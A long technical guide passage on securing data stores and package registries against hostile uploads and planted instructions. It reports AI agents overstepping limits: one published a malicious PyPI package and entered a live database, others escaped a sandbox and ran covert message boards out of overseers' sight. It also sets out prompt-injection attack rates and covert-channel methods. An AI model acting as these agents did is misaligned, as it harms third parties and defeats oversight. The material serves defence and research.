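A program that hides an address from static analysis still has to use the real address when it runs, so a monitor can record it. In *Anthropic Incident*, Sharma (2026) describes how his company, StepSecurity, runs suspect packages in short-lived sandboxes while a monitor records every outbound network call, process started and file touched. He is also promoting the company's monitoring product, and gives no figures for how many hostile packages it misses.

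In the bird survey example, the new version of the charting library contacts a server during installation. The monitor might record that the installer opened the folder where programmers keep their login keys, started a second program and tried to send data to an unfamiliar address. Any one of these actions could be innocent, but together they are hard to explain in a library that draws charts.

The analyst can also leave a decoy in the sandbox, such as a file containing a made-up password. A charting library doesn't need to open this file, so if the installer copies it and tries to send it out, that is much stronger evidence than a network connection alone.

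The monitor has to run where the upload can't reach it, or hostile code could switch it off. With gVisor, the monitor can record the system calls that gVisor intercepts. With a virtual machine, the host can record network traffic and changes to the disk, but the host needs extra software to follow individual programs inside the machine.

An analyst also has to test an upload at every stage where its code might run. Such code usually runs when a package is installed or loaded, but the malicious Microsoft versions installed a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even if nobody loads the Microsoft package. A sandbox that only installed the package could have missed the theft. The analyst should install the package, start Python again, load the package and then call some of its functions.

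Blocking the network, as the procedure requires, can hide part of an attack. If a hostile package downloads its harmful code after installation, the analyst will see the attempted download but not what the code does. A fake network inside the sandbox can accept connections and record what the program sends, including stolen data, without letting any of it leave. It can't supply the attacker's missing code, but an analyst who needs that code can fetch it separately and run it in another sandbox.

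### Code that waits

One run shows only what a program did under one set of conditions. OSV's *MAL-2026-14384* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, described a Python package that used an Amazon support team's name. During installation, the package wrote a script that paused for about 300 seconds. A sandbox that stopped every run after two minutes would record the script doing nothing but waiting.

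A longer limit would catch this package, but the store would need many more virtual machines. With 100,000 uploads a day, two-minute runs keep about 139 machines busy around the clock, and ten-minute runs need about 694. The attacker can then get past the ten-minute limit by editing one number to make the pause fifteen minutes.

Some sandboxes shorten the wait by moving the clock forward. A program can get around this by filling the time with pointless calculations, which take just as long when the clock is changed. But a harmless installer rarely has a reason to wait five minutes and then contact a server, so the store can flag code written to do this, even if the run ends before the wait is over.

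Hostile code in the charting library might act only on a certain date, or only on a computer that holds a particular company's files. It could also look for signs of a sandbox, since a freshly started machine with no documents or browsing history doesn't resemble a researcher's laptop. Realistic decoy files make the difference harder to detect, but nobody can imitate every computer an attacker might target.

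The store's operators can vary the date, language settings and files between sandbox runs. They can also use static analysis, which may find a condition that triggers harmful code but that no run met. A clean run can justify a lower estimate of the risk, but it doesn't prove that the upload is safe. Making others wait before they can install a new release gives analysts more time, but the triggering condition may still not occur during the wait.

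### How a package took a scanner's credentials

In July 2026, an AI agent's hostile Python package took credentials from a security company's scanner. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account of the incident. Anthropic was measuring the hacking skills of its model Claude Mythos 5 with a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the real internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test.

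The agent found a document in which the fictional company told new developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The agent decided to publish a package under that name with hidden code in it and wait for the company's systems to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the test's designers intended this solution.

The agent needed a PyPI account to publish anything, and an email address to open the account. It tried many email providers, then looked for a phone number to register with one of them. It tried to pay for the number by using payment credentials and finding cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a free, disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. The timeline in Anthropic's later alignment assessment, a study of why its models acted as they did, puts the publication at around action 1,400 of 1,881, so the registration checks delayed the agent for most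 of the run.

The package appeared on PyPI on 18 July as "mlflow-ui". According to OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), installing it collected settings and other information from the computer, tested whether it could reach databases and sent the results away. It then downloaded more code, which searched for database credentials and copied data.

The package ran on 15 real systems. One was the security company's scanner, which routinely installed new Python packages to check them for malware. The hidden code took credentials from the scanner, and the agent used them to enter the company's live database. The agent didn't know the company existed when it published the package. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

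Meanwhile, Kamil Mańkowski, a researcher in Vienna, had noticed the upload. Tanrıverdi reports in *Forscher stoppt Späh-Software von Anthropic* that Mańkowski runs an automated laboratory that analyses new Python software and sends him up to 100 warnings a day. He examined this package himself, recognised it as malware and reported it to PyPI, which quarantined it 18 minutes later.

Anthropic says the package was available for about an hour. In *Edition 14*, a newsletter by the same reporter, Hakan (2026) used PyPI's public log to find that it was quarantined within 18 minutes of publication. The log is better evidence than Anthropic's rounded figure. Either way, the agent had enough time to get into the database.

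Anthropic also wrote that PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, while Tanrıverdi credits Mańkowski's report. Both accounts could be true if those systems act on reports from researchers PyPI trusts.

Hakan also consulted a public database of download statistics, which shows 19 downloads of the agent's package that day through pip, Python's usual installer. This is consistent with Anthropic's count of 15 systems, since one system can download a package more than once. The real package "mlflow", whose name the agent's package resembled, had 778,243 downloads on the same day. Hakan suggests that if one per cent of those users had installed the wrong package, the attack could have stolen about 7,800 credentials in a day. The one per cent is a guess, and the actual download figures don't support it.

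### What Anthropic later corrected

Anthropic published its first account within a week of finding the incident. The later assessment changes several parts of it:

| | July account | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | One malicious package | Three versions of the package |
| The 15 systems | Real systems, one of them a security company's scanner | Probably all security vendors' sandboxes |
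| Stolen access | The company's "further infrastructure" | The company's live database |
| Main explanation | Closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model | Also biased reasoning and recklessness by the model |

Sharma, writing the day after the July account, concluded that automated systems had run the package because they trusted anything on PyPI. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors. If so, they installed the package because it might be hostile, and the incident is good evidence of how quickly a malicious package reaches scanners but poor evidence of how quickly it reaches ordinary users.

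Anthropic also withdrew its claim that the model had simply believed it was in a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent that way. When they replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this more often but carried on about as often as before.

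A single line stating that the host was live on the public internet had more effect. The model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of the replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A registry could easily add a similar notice to its replies to new publishers, but a realistic simulation of the registry would include the same notice, so an agent could still dismiss it. The experiment also covered only one model in one situation.

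Anthropic conducted this study of its own model and relied heavily on other language models to classify the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

The assessment also supports recording what a program does instead of relying on an explanation of it. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A record of the package's network connections would have shown data leaving a real machine, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

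### Analysis machines as targets

Anyone who can publish a package can get code onto a scanner that automatically installs new packages. The attacker doesn't need to know who owns the scanner or persuade anyone to choose the package. This makes a scanner easier to reach than most ordinary computers, and any credentials on it are valuable.

Anthropic mentions leaked credentials from only one of the 15 systems. The other vendors may have kept credentials out of their sandboxes or blocked stolen data from leaving, but Anthropic doesn't describe those setups. The result at least fits Sharma's rule that an analysis environment should contain no production secrets, customer data or tokens for the company's own systems.

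Connections from a sandbox can also help an attacker who steals nothing. During the run, the agent recognised that package-scanning infrastructure was installing its upload. It dismissed this as a realistic detail of the simulation, but another attacker could use such information to recognise the scanner and write a second version that stays inactive there.

A compromised scanner can also report false results. If the machine that runs an upload also decides whether to release it, hostile code can approve itself, and it might approve later uploads too if the machine isn't destroyed afterward. The sandbox should therefore return only its observations, and the controller should decide elsewhere whether to release the upload. An attacker can still falsify observations made inside the sandbox, so the controller should give more weight to network and disk records that the host collected from outside.

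### OpenAI's redesigned isolation

Attackers have broken sandbox isolation by exploiting flaws in the kernel that sandboxes share and in the services that support them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI announced a new design for its research systems, based on the assumption that an attacker may take over any single program, service or machine.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run inside virtual machines. It also restricts their network access at two independent layers, one at the sandbox and the other in the wider group of machines that hosts it. If an agent takes over a sandbox and switches off its network rules, the outer layer should still block prohibited connections. OpenAI is adding controls to stop a compromised program or service from changing the outer layer's rules.

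The layers are independent only if no single flaw or password can defeat both. A store could enforce one set of rules on the machine that hosts the sandbox and the other in a separate firewall, with different administrator accounts. But someone then has to update both whenever a sandbox needs a new permitted address, and a mistake in either can block legitimate tasks.

In July, an agent got out of its sandbox even though the sandbox ran inside a virtual machine and OpenAI's network controls had blocked the agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly. It got out through the internal package archive, which could fetch material from outside. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. High-risk code may use only a service that provides cached internet content, and only when a task needs it.

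OpenAI also plans to monitor the machines that host sandboxes for unusual activity, plant decoys that raise an alarm when someone touches them, and regularly use its own models to search for weaknesses. The company is describing its own work, some of which is unfinished, and the report gives no test results for the new design.

A data store can often use a simpler design than OpenAI's, because converting a file or producing a preview doesn't require a package archive or the internet. The controller can attach a read-only disk with the upload and a small empty disk for the result, and give the virtual machine no network connection. The upload then has no supporting service to attack while it runs. After the machine shuts down, the controller reads the result and checks its format. Hostile code may have written to the result disk, so the controller needs a safe way to read it. It can treat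 the disk as a plain sequence of bytes with a fixed maximum length, which avoids interpreting folders or file names that the upload created.

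## Stopping stored text from becoming instructions for other AI systems

A sandbox can keep an uploaded program away from passwords and the network, but it does little to stop another AI system from following instructions in uploaded text. The bird survey's table may have valid dates and counts and pass every check described so far, even if one of the observers' comments contains a request to send a copy of the table to an outside address. An agent that reads the comment weeks later as part of its work may send the copy, using its own tools and permissions.

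A parameterised query protects a database from this kind of confusion by keeping the command separate from the value. Language models have no equivalent. They receive the operator's rules, the user's request and the observer's comment in one stream of text, and have to infer from wording and position what each part is for. Developers mark the parts and train models to give the operator's rules more weight than retrieved text. This helps, but the model only learns a tendency to treat the parts differently, and no parser enforces the distinction.

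Rejecting text that contains instructions won't solve the problem, because a setup guide is almost entirely instructions. A comment such as "leave out the 2019 counts, the observer was ill" is also an instruction, and a good agent should probably act on it.

### What an injected protocol can look like

The injected protocols introduced at the start can take three forms, which call for different checks.

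A document, an agent's memory, a skill file or a setup guide can contain instructions for an AI system that reads it later. The writer and that system never need to be in contact, and the system usually has no indication that anyone is trying to direct it. The data store's owner can look for such instructions, but they may resemble ordinary documentation.

Agents can develop a messaging convention in a data store only if those that read from it also write to it. This can happen without an attacker, when one agent leaves a note and another replies. Each message may be harmless, so the owner has to ask why agents with separate tasks are exchanging messages.

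**A drop box for commands and results** lets two parties work together without connecting to each other. One party writes a command to a file in the store, and a program elsewhere fetches the file, carries out the command and uploads the result. The agents that broke into Hugging Face controlled its machines this way, through a public dataset. OpenAI also found that a separate agent had read four result files from a public dataset without connecting to the compromised machines.

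A command file can be valid, so the way others use it reveals more than its content does. The program on Hugging Face's machines fetched its commands every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day from each machine. Few readers of a bird dataset would fetch a file that often, although a live weather display might. The store could also delay the release of each new version by an hour, which would make a drop box very slow but would also ruin the weather display.

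### How often planted text works

Researchers have measured attacks on memories, documents, setup guides and code repositories. Their success rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked.

Chu cites MINJA, a 2025 attack that plants entries in an agent's memory using only queries sent to the agent. The planting succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time. This shows that the tested memories were poorly guarded, but it doesn't measure how often an agent later acted on a planted entry. The tests of fake compliance policies described earlier did measure how retrieved documents affected the agents that read them, and the agents usually broke the real rules.

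*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* tested setup guides with nine pairings of a model and a harness, the program that carries out a model's tool calls and controls its permissions. Each agent received a newly copied project and a plain request to install what it needed, with no mention of security. The researchers had planted a different problem in each project. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything. Adding up the nine pairings gives these results:

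| What the project contained | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 |
| A plausible alternative spelling, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| An untrusted registry at a local address | 17 of 90 |
| An untrusted registry on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| An untrusted registry listed only in the requirements file | 25 of 90 |
| A version with a published security flaw | 0 of 270 |
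| An error message recommending an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

Agents noticed wrong package names but mostly accepted wrong sources. Many companies run their own registries, so a line that adds one looks normal. Every agent refused to install a package recommended only by a program's error message, yet most followed equally unsupported directions in the project's own files. Agents therefore seem more likely to follow a planted instruction when it appears where they expect to find instructions.

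Detection depended as much on the harness as on the model. With the same files, Claude Opus 4.8 caught the local registry in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never caught the internet registry in Claude Code but always caught it in Copilot CLI. A store's owner can't know which model and harness will read an upload, so it is risky to rely on them to catch harmful instructions.

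*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojanForge, a system that hides harmful code in a code repository where an agent's normal work will run it. TrojanForge tests each disguise on the target agent and revises it after a failure. Against a coding agent based on a DeepSeek model, a single attempt made without studying the agent succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time at stealing data and never at deleting files. TrojanForge succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time at stealing data, 44.1 per cent at deleting files, and 94.1 per cent at planting a backdoor, a hidden way into the finished program.

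Across four harnesses, the overall success rates ranged from 65 per cent for Claude Code to 75 per cent for the DeepSeek agent. TrojanForge needed about five to eight trials per repository, so these rates show how often a patient attacker eventually finds a disguise that works. They are more relevant to the owner of a popular project, which is worth an attacker's time, while the lower single-attempt rates are a better guide for a registry worried about crude bulk uploads.

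Chu's survey of 116 papers found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, although stored instructions often work this way. Azarafrooz's test, described earlier, begins to fill this gap but is too small to give reliable rates.

### Text that spreads from one agent to another

A planted instruction can reach more AI agents if it makes each one pass it on. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with an attack called Morris II. They used AI email assistants that save incoming messages and search them when drafting replies. An email contained text that led an assistant to copy the same text into its reply, along with private information. The recipient's assistant saved the reply and could then repeat the process. The researchers ran the attack only on their own test systems.

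This design depends on the saved email, because without it the text would disappear when the assistant finished its reply. How widely the text spreads depends on how many new assistants each affected one affects. If an assistant sends the copied text to ten others, and each has a 5 per cent chance of retrieving and obeying it, the average is 0.5 and the text dies out. At 20 per cent the average is 2, and the number of newly affected assistants doubles at each step. A store's filter can therefore stop the spread without being perfect, as long as it brings the average below one.

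Exact copying also makes such text easier to catch. A mail system can compare an agent's outgoing message with what the agent has just read, and hold back the message if long passages match. This would also hold back many legitimate replies, because people and assistants often quote earlier emails.

Later cases didn't depend on exact copying. In the whale project described at the start, agents wrote about the theme in their own words, so a filter that compared passages would probably have missed it. A short warning stopped most of that spread, but those agents had little to gain from the idea they were passing on, whereas OpenAI's agents joined a message board that was useful to them.

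### The message board in OpenAI's package archive

The board began in May 2026, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in the package archive: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this, and over time many added their own. The shared credential described earlier let them write to the archive.

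OpenAI thinks its training made unauthorised communication between agents more likely. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised a channel. Training rewarded them when this helped with the task, which made them more likely to do it again. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

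Several people saw signs of the board early on. An internal team noticed an agent using it around 26 May. On 27 June, responders investigating a network alert found that agents were using the archive to exchange messages, and advised that the test didn't have to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the board's significance in early July, when the company rebuilt the archive. An owner who finds unexplained messages in a store should investigate them, even if each one looks trivial.

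After the rebuild, agents resumed messaging on 8 July by putting messages in the names of new folders. Wijk and colleagues found that this took only the permissions needed to install packages, which helps to explain why removing the shared credential hadn't stopped them. The archive also didn't keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see what others were fetching and realised that they weren't alone. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

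The agents soon developed conventions. Each message started with the same two letters, which put it at the top of the list their tool displayed. Agents named themselves and addressed messages to one another. They used agreed words to claim a piece of work, ask others to wait or veto a change, though this didn't always prevent conflicts. Anyone could write under any name, and some agents eventually began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. To share a file, agents encoded it and split it across hundreds or thousands of folder names.

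By 19 July the main board held about 1.2 million entries. Wijk and colleagues identified roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages among them. The board also served as a memory, because an agent's messages stayed in the archive even when its container was reset and the agent returned to an earlier state.

### Orders or useful information?

Agents clearly used the messages to direct some of the work. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. Other agents acted as recruiters and pressed agents to run risky experiments for the group when those agents had little time left. Some agreed, even though the experiment would probably make them fail their own task.

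Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have taken such requests as instructions, and OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident. But METR found that the most common reason for joining the attack was curiosity about how the test's automated scorer worked, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part, even though the agents knew it was outside their task.

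Most research on prompt injection assumes that the agent reading the text is trying to serve its user and has been misled. A warning that the text is untrustworthy may help such an agent. The warning offers less protection when the agent recognises what the text is and chooses to use it, so in that case the store has to keep the agent that wrote the text apart from the agent reading it.

The account of May and June is OpenAI's own, because it asked the outside investigators to concentrate on 7 to 13 July. The investigators had six days to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes. The number of entries is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the archive, but judgements about what the agents under investigation were trying to do are less reliable.

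On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication in the archive during the days under investigation, so most of the 311 probably carried little traffic. However, the agents could have continued exchanging messages in any that remained open.

Other stores, such as public wikis, can have the same problem. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* summarises an investigation of about 18,000 messages that appeared on a few such wikis over six weeks, starting on 11 May. The writers used over 3,700 different names. They identified themselves as OpenAI's agents, which is weaker evidence than a company's own logs. A wiki's owner can't simply withdraw write access, because the wiki exists for strangers to write to. Automated investigation helps only partly. *How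 good are slop-vestigators?* tested AI models on investigating a message board of this kind, and the best covered up to 51 per cent of the findings on the researchers' list.

### Every writable field is content

Wijk and colleagues also found messages outside folder names. Some agents wrote them in the property fields attached to stored items. Others asked the archive to fetch discussion pages that didn't exist, using the message as the page's name. The archive recorded these names, so agents could store text by making read requests.

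The owner of a data store should therefore treat every field a writer can influence as content. In the bird dataset, this includes column headings, version notes, tags and the account's display name. The owner should list all such fields, including those the store fills in from a request, and note who can read each one, because any field that one agent can write and another can read is a possible channel for instructions.

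The owner can also calculate how much a field can carry. Information is measured in bits, and one bit distinguishes between two possibilities. A field with N permitted values therefore carries at most:

bits per write = log₂ N

If a writer can choose a 255-character name using a set of 64 symbols, each character carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits and the name carries 255 × 6 = 1,530 bits, enough for a couple of sentences. If the writer has to choose one of 16 labels instead, the field carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

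| Field | Permitted values | Bits per write | Writes needed to send 1,530 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name assigned by the store | 1 | 0 | Impossible |
| Choice of label | 16 | 4 | 383 |
| Bird count from 0 to 100,000 | 100,001 | 16.6 | 93 |
| Free name of 255 characters | 64²⁵⁵ | 1,530 | 1 |

The total amount of data that agents can send is the number of writes multiplied by the bits in each. With free names of this size, 1.2 million entries could hold up to about 230 MB. With 16 labels, the same number of writes could still carry 600,000 bytes, about as much text as a long novel. The owner therefore has to limit the number of writes too. An agent that can change a label only ten times a day needs 39 days to send the 1,530 bits, but a thousand agents with the same limit can together send 5,000 bytes a day.

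The formula gives a maximum and doesn't measure harm. Two agents that have agreed on a code can use a single bit to mean "start now". A label is much less useful for recruiting a new agent, which first has to learn the code. OpenAI's board grew quickly because any agent that found it could read it without preparation. Fixed fields are therefore more likely to stop a board from gaining members than to stop secret signals between agents that already cooperate.

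No useful store can reduce the total to zero. The numbers alone in a table of a thousand bird counts can carry about 16,600 bits, and rules about format cannot distinguish a count that encodes a message from a real one. The calculation is most useful for finding fields that can hold far more information than their purpose requires, such as a free-form folder name on a machine that only installs packages.

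### Keeping agents apart and fields fixed

Two agents can't exchange messages through a store if neither can see what the other writes. The owner of a package archive can let every run read the same approved packages while giving each run a private record of its requests. Agents working on unrelated tests then can't leave each other notes in a shared request list.

Keeping a private copy of packages for each run can waste storage. A thousand runs that each store the same 2 GB of packages use 2 TB. The store can avoid this by keeping one copy internally and separating only what each run can see. Runs could still pass small amounts of information through timing, because a package that another run has already requested may arrive faster, and an agent could read the difference as one bit. Preventing this would mean slowing down every request, which is rarely worthwhile.

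A team of agents working on a common task needs to communicate. The owner can give the team a dedicated channel, such as a task list that people also read, and block other teams from it. People can then look for unexpected projects in one known place. The agents can still agree on something harmful there, but the separation limits how far it spreads.

For fields that remain visible to many agents, the store can generate names itself and offer labels from a fixed list. It can put everything else in a single description field. However, researchers whose data fits none of the labels have to request a new one, and people lose the file names they use to remember what is in a file. A reasonable compromise is to keep descriptive names for people and show agents only the generated ones.

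### Marking text as untrusted

A description field still has to hold sentences, and some agents need to read them. The store can label each sentence it delivers as text from an outside writer. The agent's harness then places the sentence between markers and instructs the model to treat anything inside them as material to examine.

Putting markers around stored text takes little effort, but a writer can include a fake closing marker so that the rest of the text appears to come from the operator. Using a new random marker for each reading prevents the writer from knowing what to imitate. The model may still follow instructions inside the markers, since markers only influence how it reads the text.

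Warnings seem to work best when they name the exact danger. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, three OpenAI models never caught a registry hidden in the requirements file when they had no security advice. The most detailed warning about names and sources raised their detection rate to 93 per cent. That warning didn't improve detection of a package version with a known security flaw, because it didn't mention versions. When told to check versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the same flawed version in all 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without that instruction.

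A check outside the model avoids this weakness. The same researchers built one that compares every package's name, source and version with fixed rules before any code runs, and they report that it closed most of the gaps. The check would refuse an unapproved registry whatever the setup guide contained. Someone has to maintain the list of approved registries, and a company's agents can't use a new registry until the company adds it to the list.

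An owner might also ask a language model to search stored text for hidden instructions, but that model could itself be influenced by what it reads. Azarafrooz describes attacks in which each message is harmless alone, but together the messages form an instruction to a checker that reads them in sequence. Wijk and colleagues noticed a milder effect, in which the model they used for analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. A checking model should therefore have no tools and return only a verdict from a short list.

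### CaMeL and information-flow control

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to restore the separation between instructions and data that a parameterised query provides. Because a model may be fooled by what it reads, CaMeL restricts the actions that can result.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find this week's total in the observers' notes and email it to Maria. CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

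1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, extracts the counts, adds them up, looks up Maria's address in the contacts and sends the email.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out these steps in order.
3. When a step requires reading the notes, the interpreter passes them to another model that has no tools. That model can return only the requested values, here a list of whole numbers.
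4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. It might require that the address come from the user or the contacts.

If an observer's note contained a request to send everything to a stranger, the request would fail because the model that reads the note can't send email, and the model that planned the email never sees the note. But a false count of 9,000 puffins in the note would still pass through every step and reach Maria, because the policy controls where values go but doesn't check whether they are true.

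The records in step 4 are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Each value has labels, and any result gets the strictest labels of the values used to compute it. An average of ten counts is untrusted if one of the counts is untrusted, and a summary that includes a password is as secret as the password. The interpreter then uses the labels to determine which actions to allow.

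A data store can break this protection by losing the labels. In Azarafrooz's example, an agent reads a secret in a settings file and summarises it in a weekly digest. In a later session, another agent attaches the digest to a report for someone outside. Nothing in the digest shows that the secret came from a protected file. The store should keep the label with the digest, in a field that agents can't edit, and always return the two together.

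Unlike a warning, these designs need extra calls to models and someone to write the policies. If the policies are too strict, the assistant will keep interrupting the user to ask for permission. Labels can also spread until almost everything is marked untrusted, since most useful results depend on at least one outside document.

CaMeL is also poorly suited to tasks in which the text is supposed to determine the actions, such as "Follow the setup guide", because it plans its actions before reading untrusted text. The owner could let the guide's text determine which of a few permitted actions the system takes, such as installing packages from an approved registry. Some projects won't install under those limits, so a person will have to set them up.

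### Attackers who adapt

Reported success rates for these defences depend heavily on who attacks them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, re-examined twelve published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to bypass models' safety training. Some warned the model, some trained it to resist and others filtered its input. In the originally published tests, which often used a fixed collection of known attacks, most of the defences stopped almost every attack.

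The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence. Automated methods tried an attack and revised it based on the result, and people also tried to break the defences by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences.

The TrojanForge results show the same pattern in code repositories, where attacks that rarely worked at first often worked after revision. A real attacker may get few attempts and see little of how the target AI system responds, but can install a popular coding agent and practise on it privately. Disguises developed against one agent carry over to others to some extent. Those developed against Claude Code to steal data worked on the other three harnesses 78.6 per cent of the time on average. Disguises developed on the other harnesses worked on Claude Code 32.3 per cent of the time.

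CaMeL should resist this kind of practice better, because rewording a note doesn't change which actions the interpreter permits. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the policy allows, a bug in the interpreter, or a false value that the user will accept. Choi and colleagues' tests of well-defended agents, described earlier, suggest that false values are the most likely route. The agent should therefore look up important values, such as a payment address or the source of a package, in a record that outside writers can't change.

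## Releasing uploads, tracing them and withdrawing them

An upload that has passed every check may still be harmful, because a scanner missed something or the code does nothing until a certain date. The owner of a data store can limit the damage by delaying the release until more people and programs have examined the upload. The owner also needs records of exactly what the store released, so that they can find and withdraw every copy later.

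### Quarantine and waiting periods

A store can quarantine an upload until its checks finish, or release it first and quarantine it if someone reports a problem. PyPI mainly quarantines projects after release. Anyone can install a new package as soon as its author publishes it, and PyPI quarantines the project if it receives credible reports of malware. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), installers can't find a quarantined project and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it.

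Before 2024, the main option for PyPI's administrators was to delete the project, which is almost impossible to undo. They can now quarantine it instead, and because a quarantine can be lifted, they have less reason to hesitate over an uncertain report. Between August and December 2024 they quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one, after its owner fixed a breach of PyPI's rule against deliberately unreadable code. Since they reversed so few quarantines, they could probably have acted on weaker evidence.

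PyPI then planned to quarantine projects automatically, for example when two trusted researchers reported the same project. In March 2026 such a system quarantined the package telnyx after attackers published hostile versions of it, according to PyPI's *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026). Requiring trusted reporters makes it harder for a rival to get a harmless package quarantined through false reports. But in the 2024 design a quarantine covers the whole project, so readers also lose access to its older, harmless versions.

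A waiting period, often called a cooldown, applies to every new release, whether or not anyone suspects it. Readers can impose one by setting their installer to ignore any release less than, say, three days old. Alternatively, the store can hold each release for three days before serving it.

### How long hostile packages stay available

The benefit of waiting depends on how quickly someone finds and removes a hostile package. For popular packages that attackers have taken over, this often takes only hours:

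| Package or attack | Time available |
|---|---|
| chalk, debug and others (npm, September 2025) | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM (PyPI, March 2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| axios (npm, March 2026) | About 3 hours |
| telnyx (PyPI, March 2026) | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| s1ngularity attack (npm) | About 4 hours |

The figures for chalk and debug come from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Those for axios and s1ngularity come from Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns*, which calculates that a 12-hour wait would have blocked both attacks. Hostile uploads can still do a lot of harm in a few hours. People and automated systems downloaded the hostile versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times.

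Less popular malicious packages can stay available much longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until someone discovered it in November 2024, after 37,100 downloads. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) studied an older set of attacks and found that malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days before being publicly reported. The median was 67 days, so a few very long cases raised the average.

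Registries have become faster since then. PyPI (2025) handled 66 per cent of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92 per cent within a day. However, PyPI counts the time from the report, and a package that nobody reports can stay up indefinitely. Collections of known attacks have the same bias because they leave out undiscovered attacks.

### One package removed after an hour, another after ten days

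Suppose two hostile packages each get ten installs an hour from people who take the newest version their settings allow. The registry removes package A after one hour and package B after ten days. The number of harmful installs is:

installs = installs per hour × (hours until removal − hours of waiting)

If the wait is longer than the time until removal, the result is zero.

| Readers' wait | Installs of A | Installs of B |
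|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2,400 |
| One day | 0 | 2,160 |
| Seven days | 0 | 720 |

A one-day wait prevents every install of A but only 10 per cent of B's installs. A seven-day wait prevents 70 per cent of B's installs, and a ten-day wait would prevent them all, but readers would also get every harmless release ten days late.

Seven days is a popular waiting period before installing a new release. William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in 2025, found that eight of the ten attacks he examined had lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 64.3 per cent of configurations with a general delay used seven days. Dependabot is a GitHub tool that proposes updates to the packages a project uses. One project had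 misspelled the name of the setting, so its four-day wait had no effect. An owner should therefore test a wait by publishing a harmless release and confirming that the installer ignores it.

### If everyone waits

The calculation assumes that the registry removes B on the tenth day regardless of how many people install it. Critics of waiting periods doubt this. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects to Woodruff's estimate because nobody knows how long attacks would last if everyone waited. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait benefit from others who install new releases first and discover the problems.

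Security companies and researchers install new packages to test them. The hostile package that Anthropic's model published in July 2026 reached scanners within the hour, and a researcher's automated laboratory detected it. These systems would keep working if ordinary readers waited to use new packages.

But ordinary readers find some attacks. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, the first 79 minutes after the upload. If all users had waited three days, some of those reports would have come later. In the example, if having fewer early users meant that the registry removed B after fourteen days instead of ten, readers with a seven-day wait would install it 1,680 times instead of 720. That is still fewer than the 2,400 installs without a wait.

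So far, few projects have chosen to wait. By the end of April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 popular repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied had set Dependabot to wait. In July GitHub made a three-day wait the default, so the free-rider problem may get worse.

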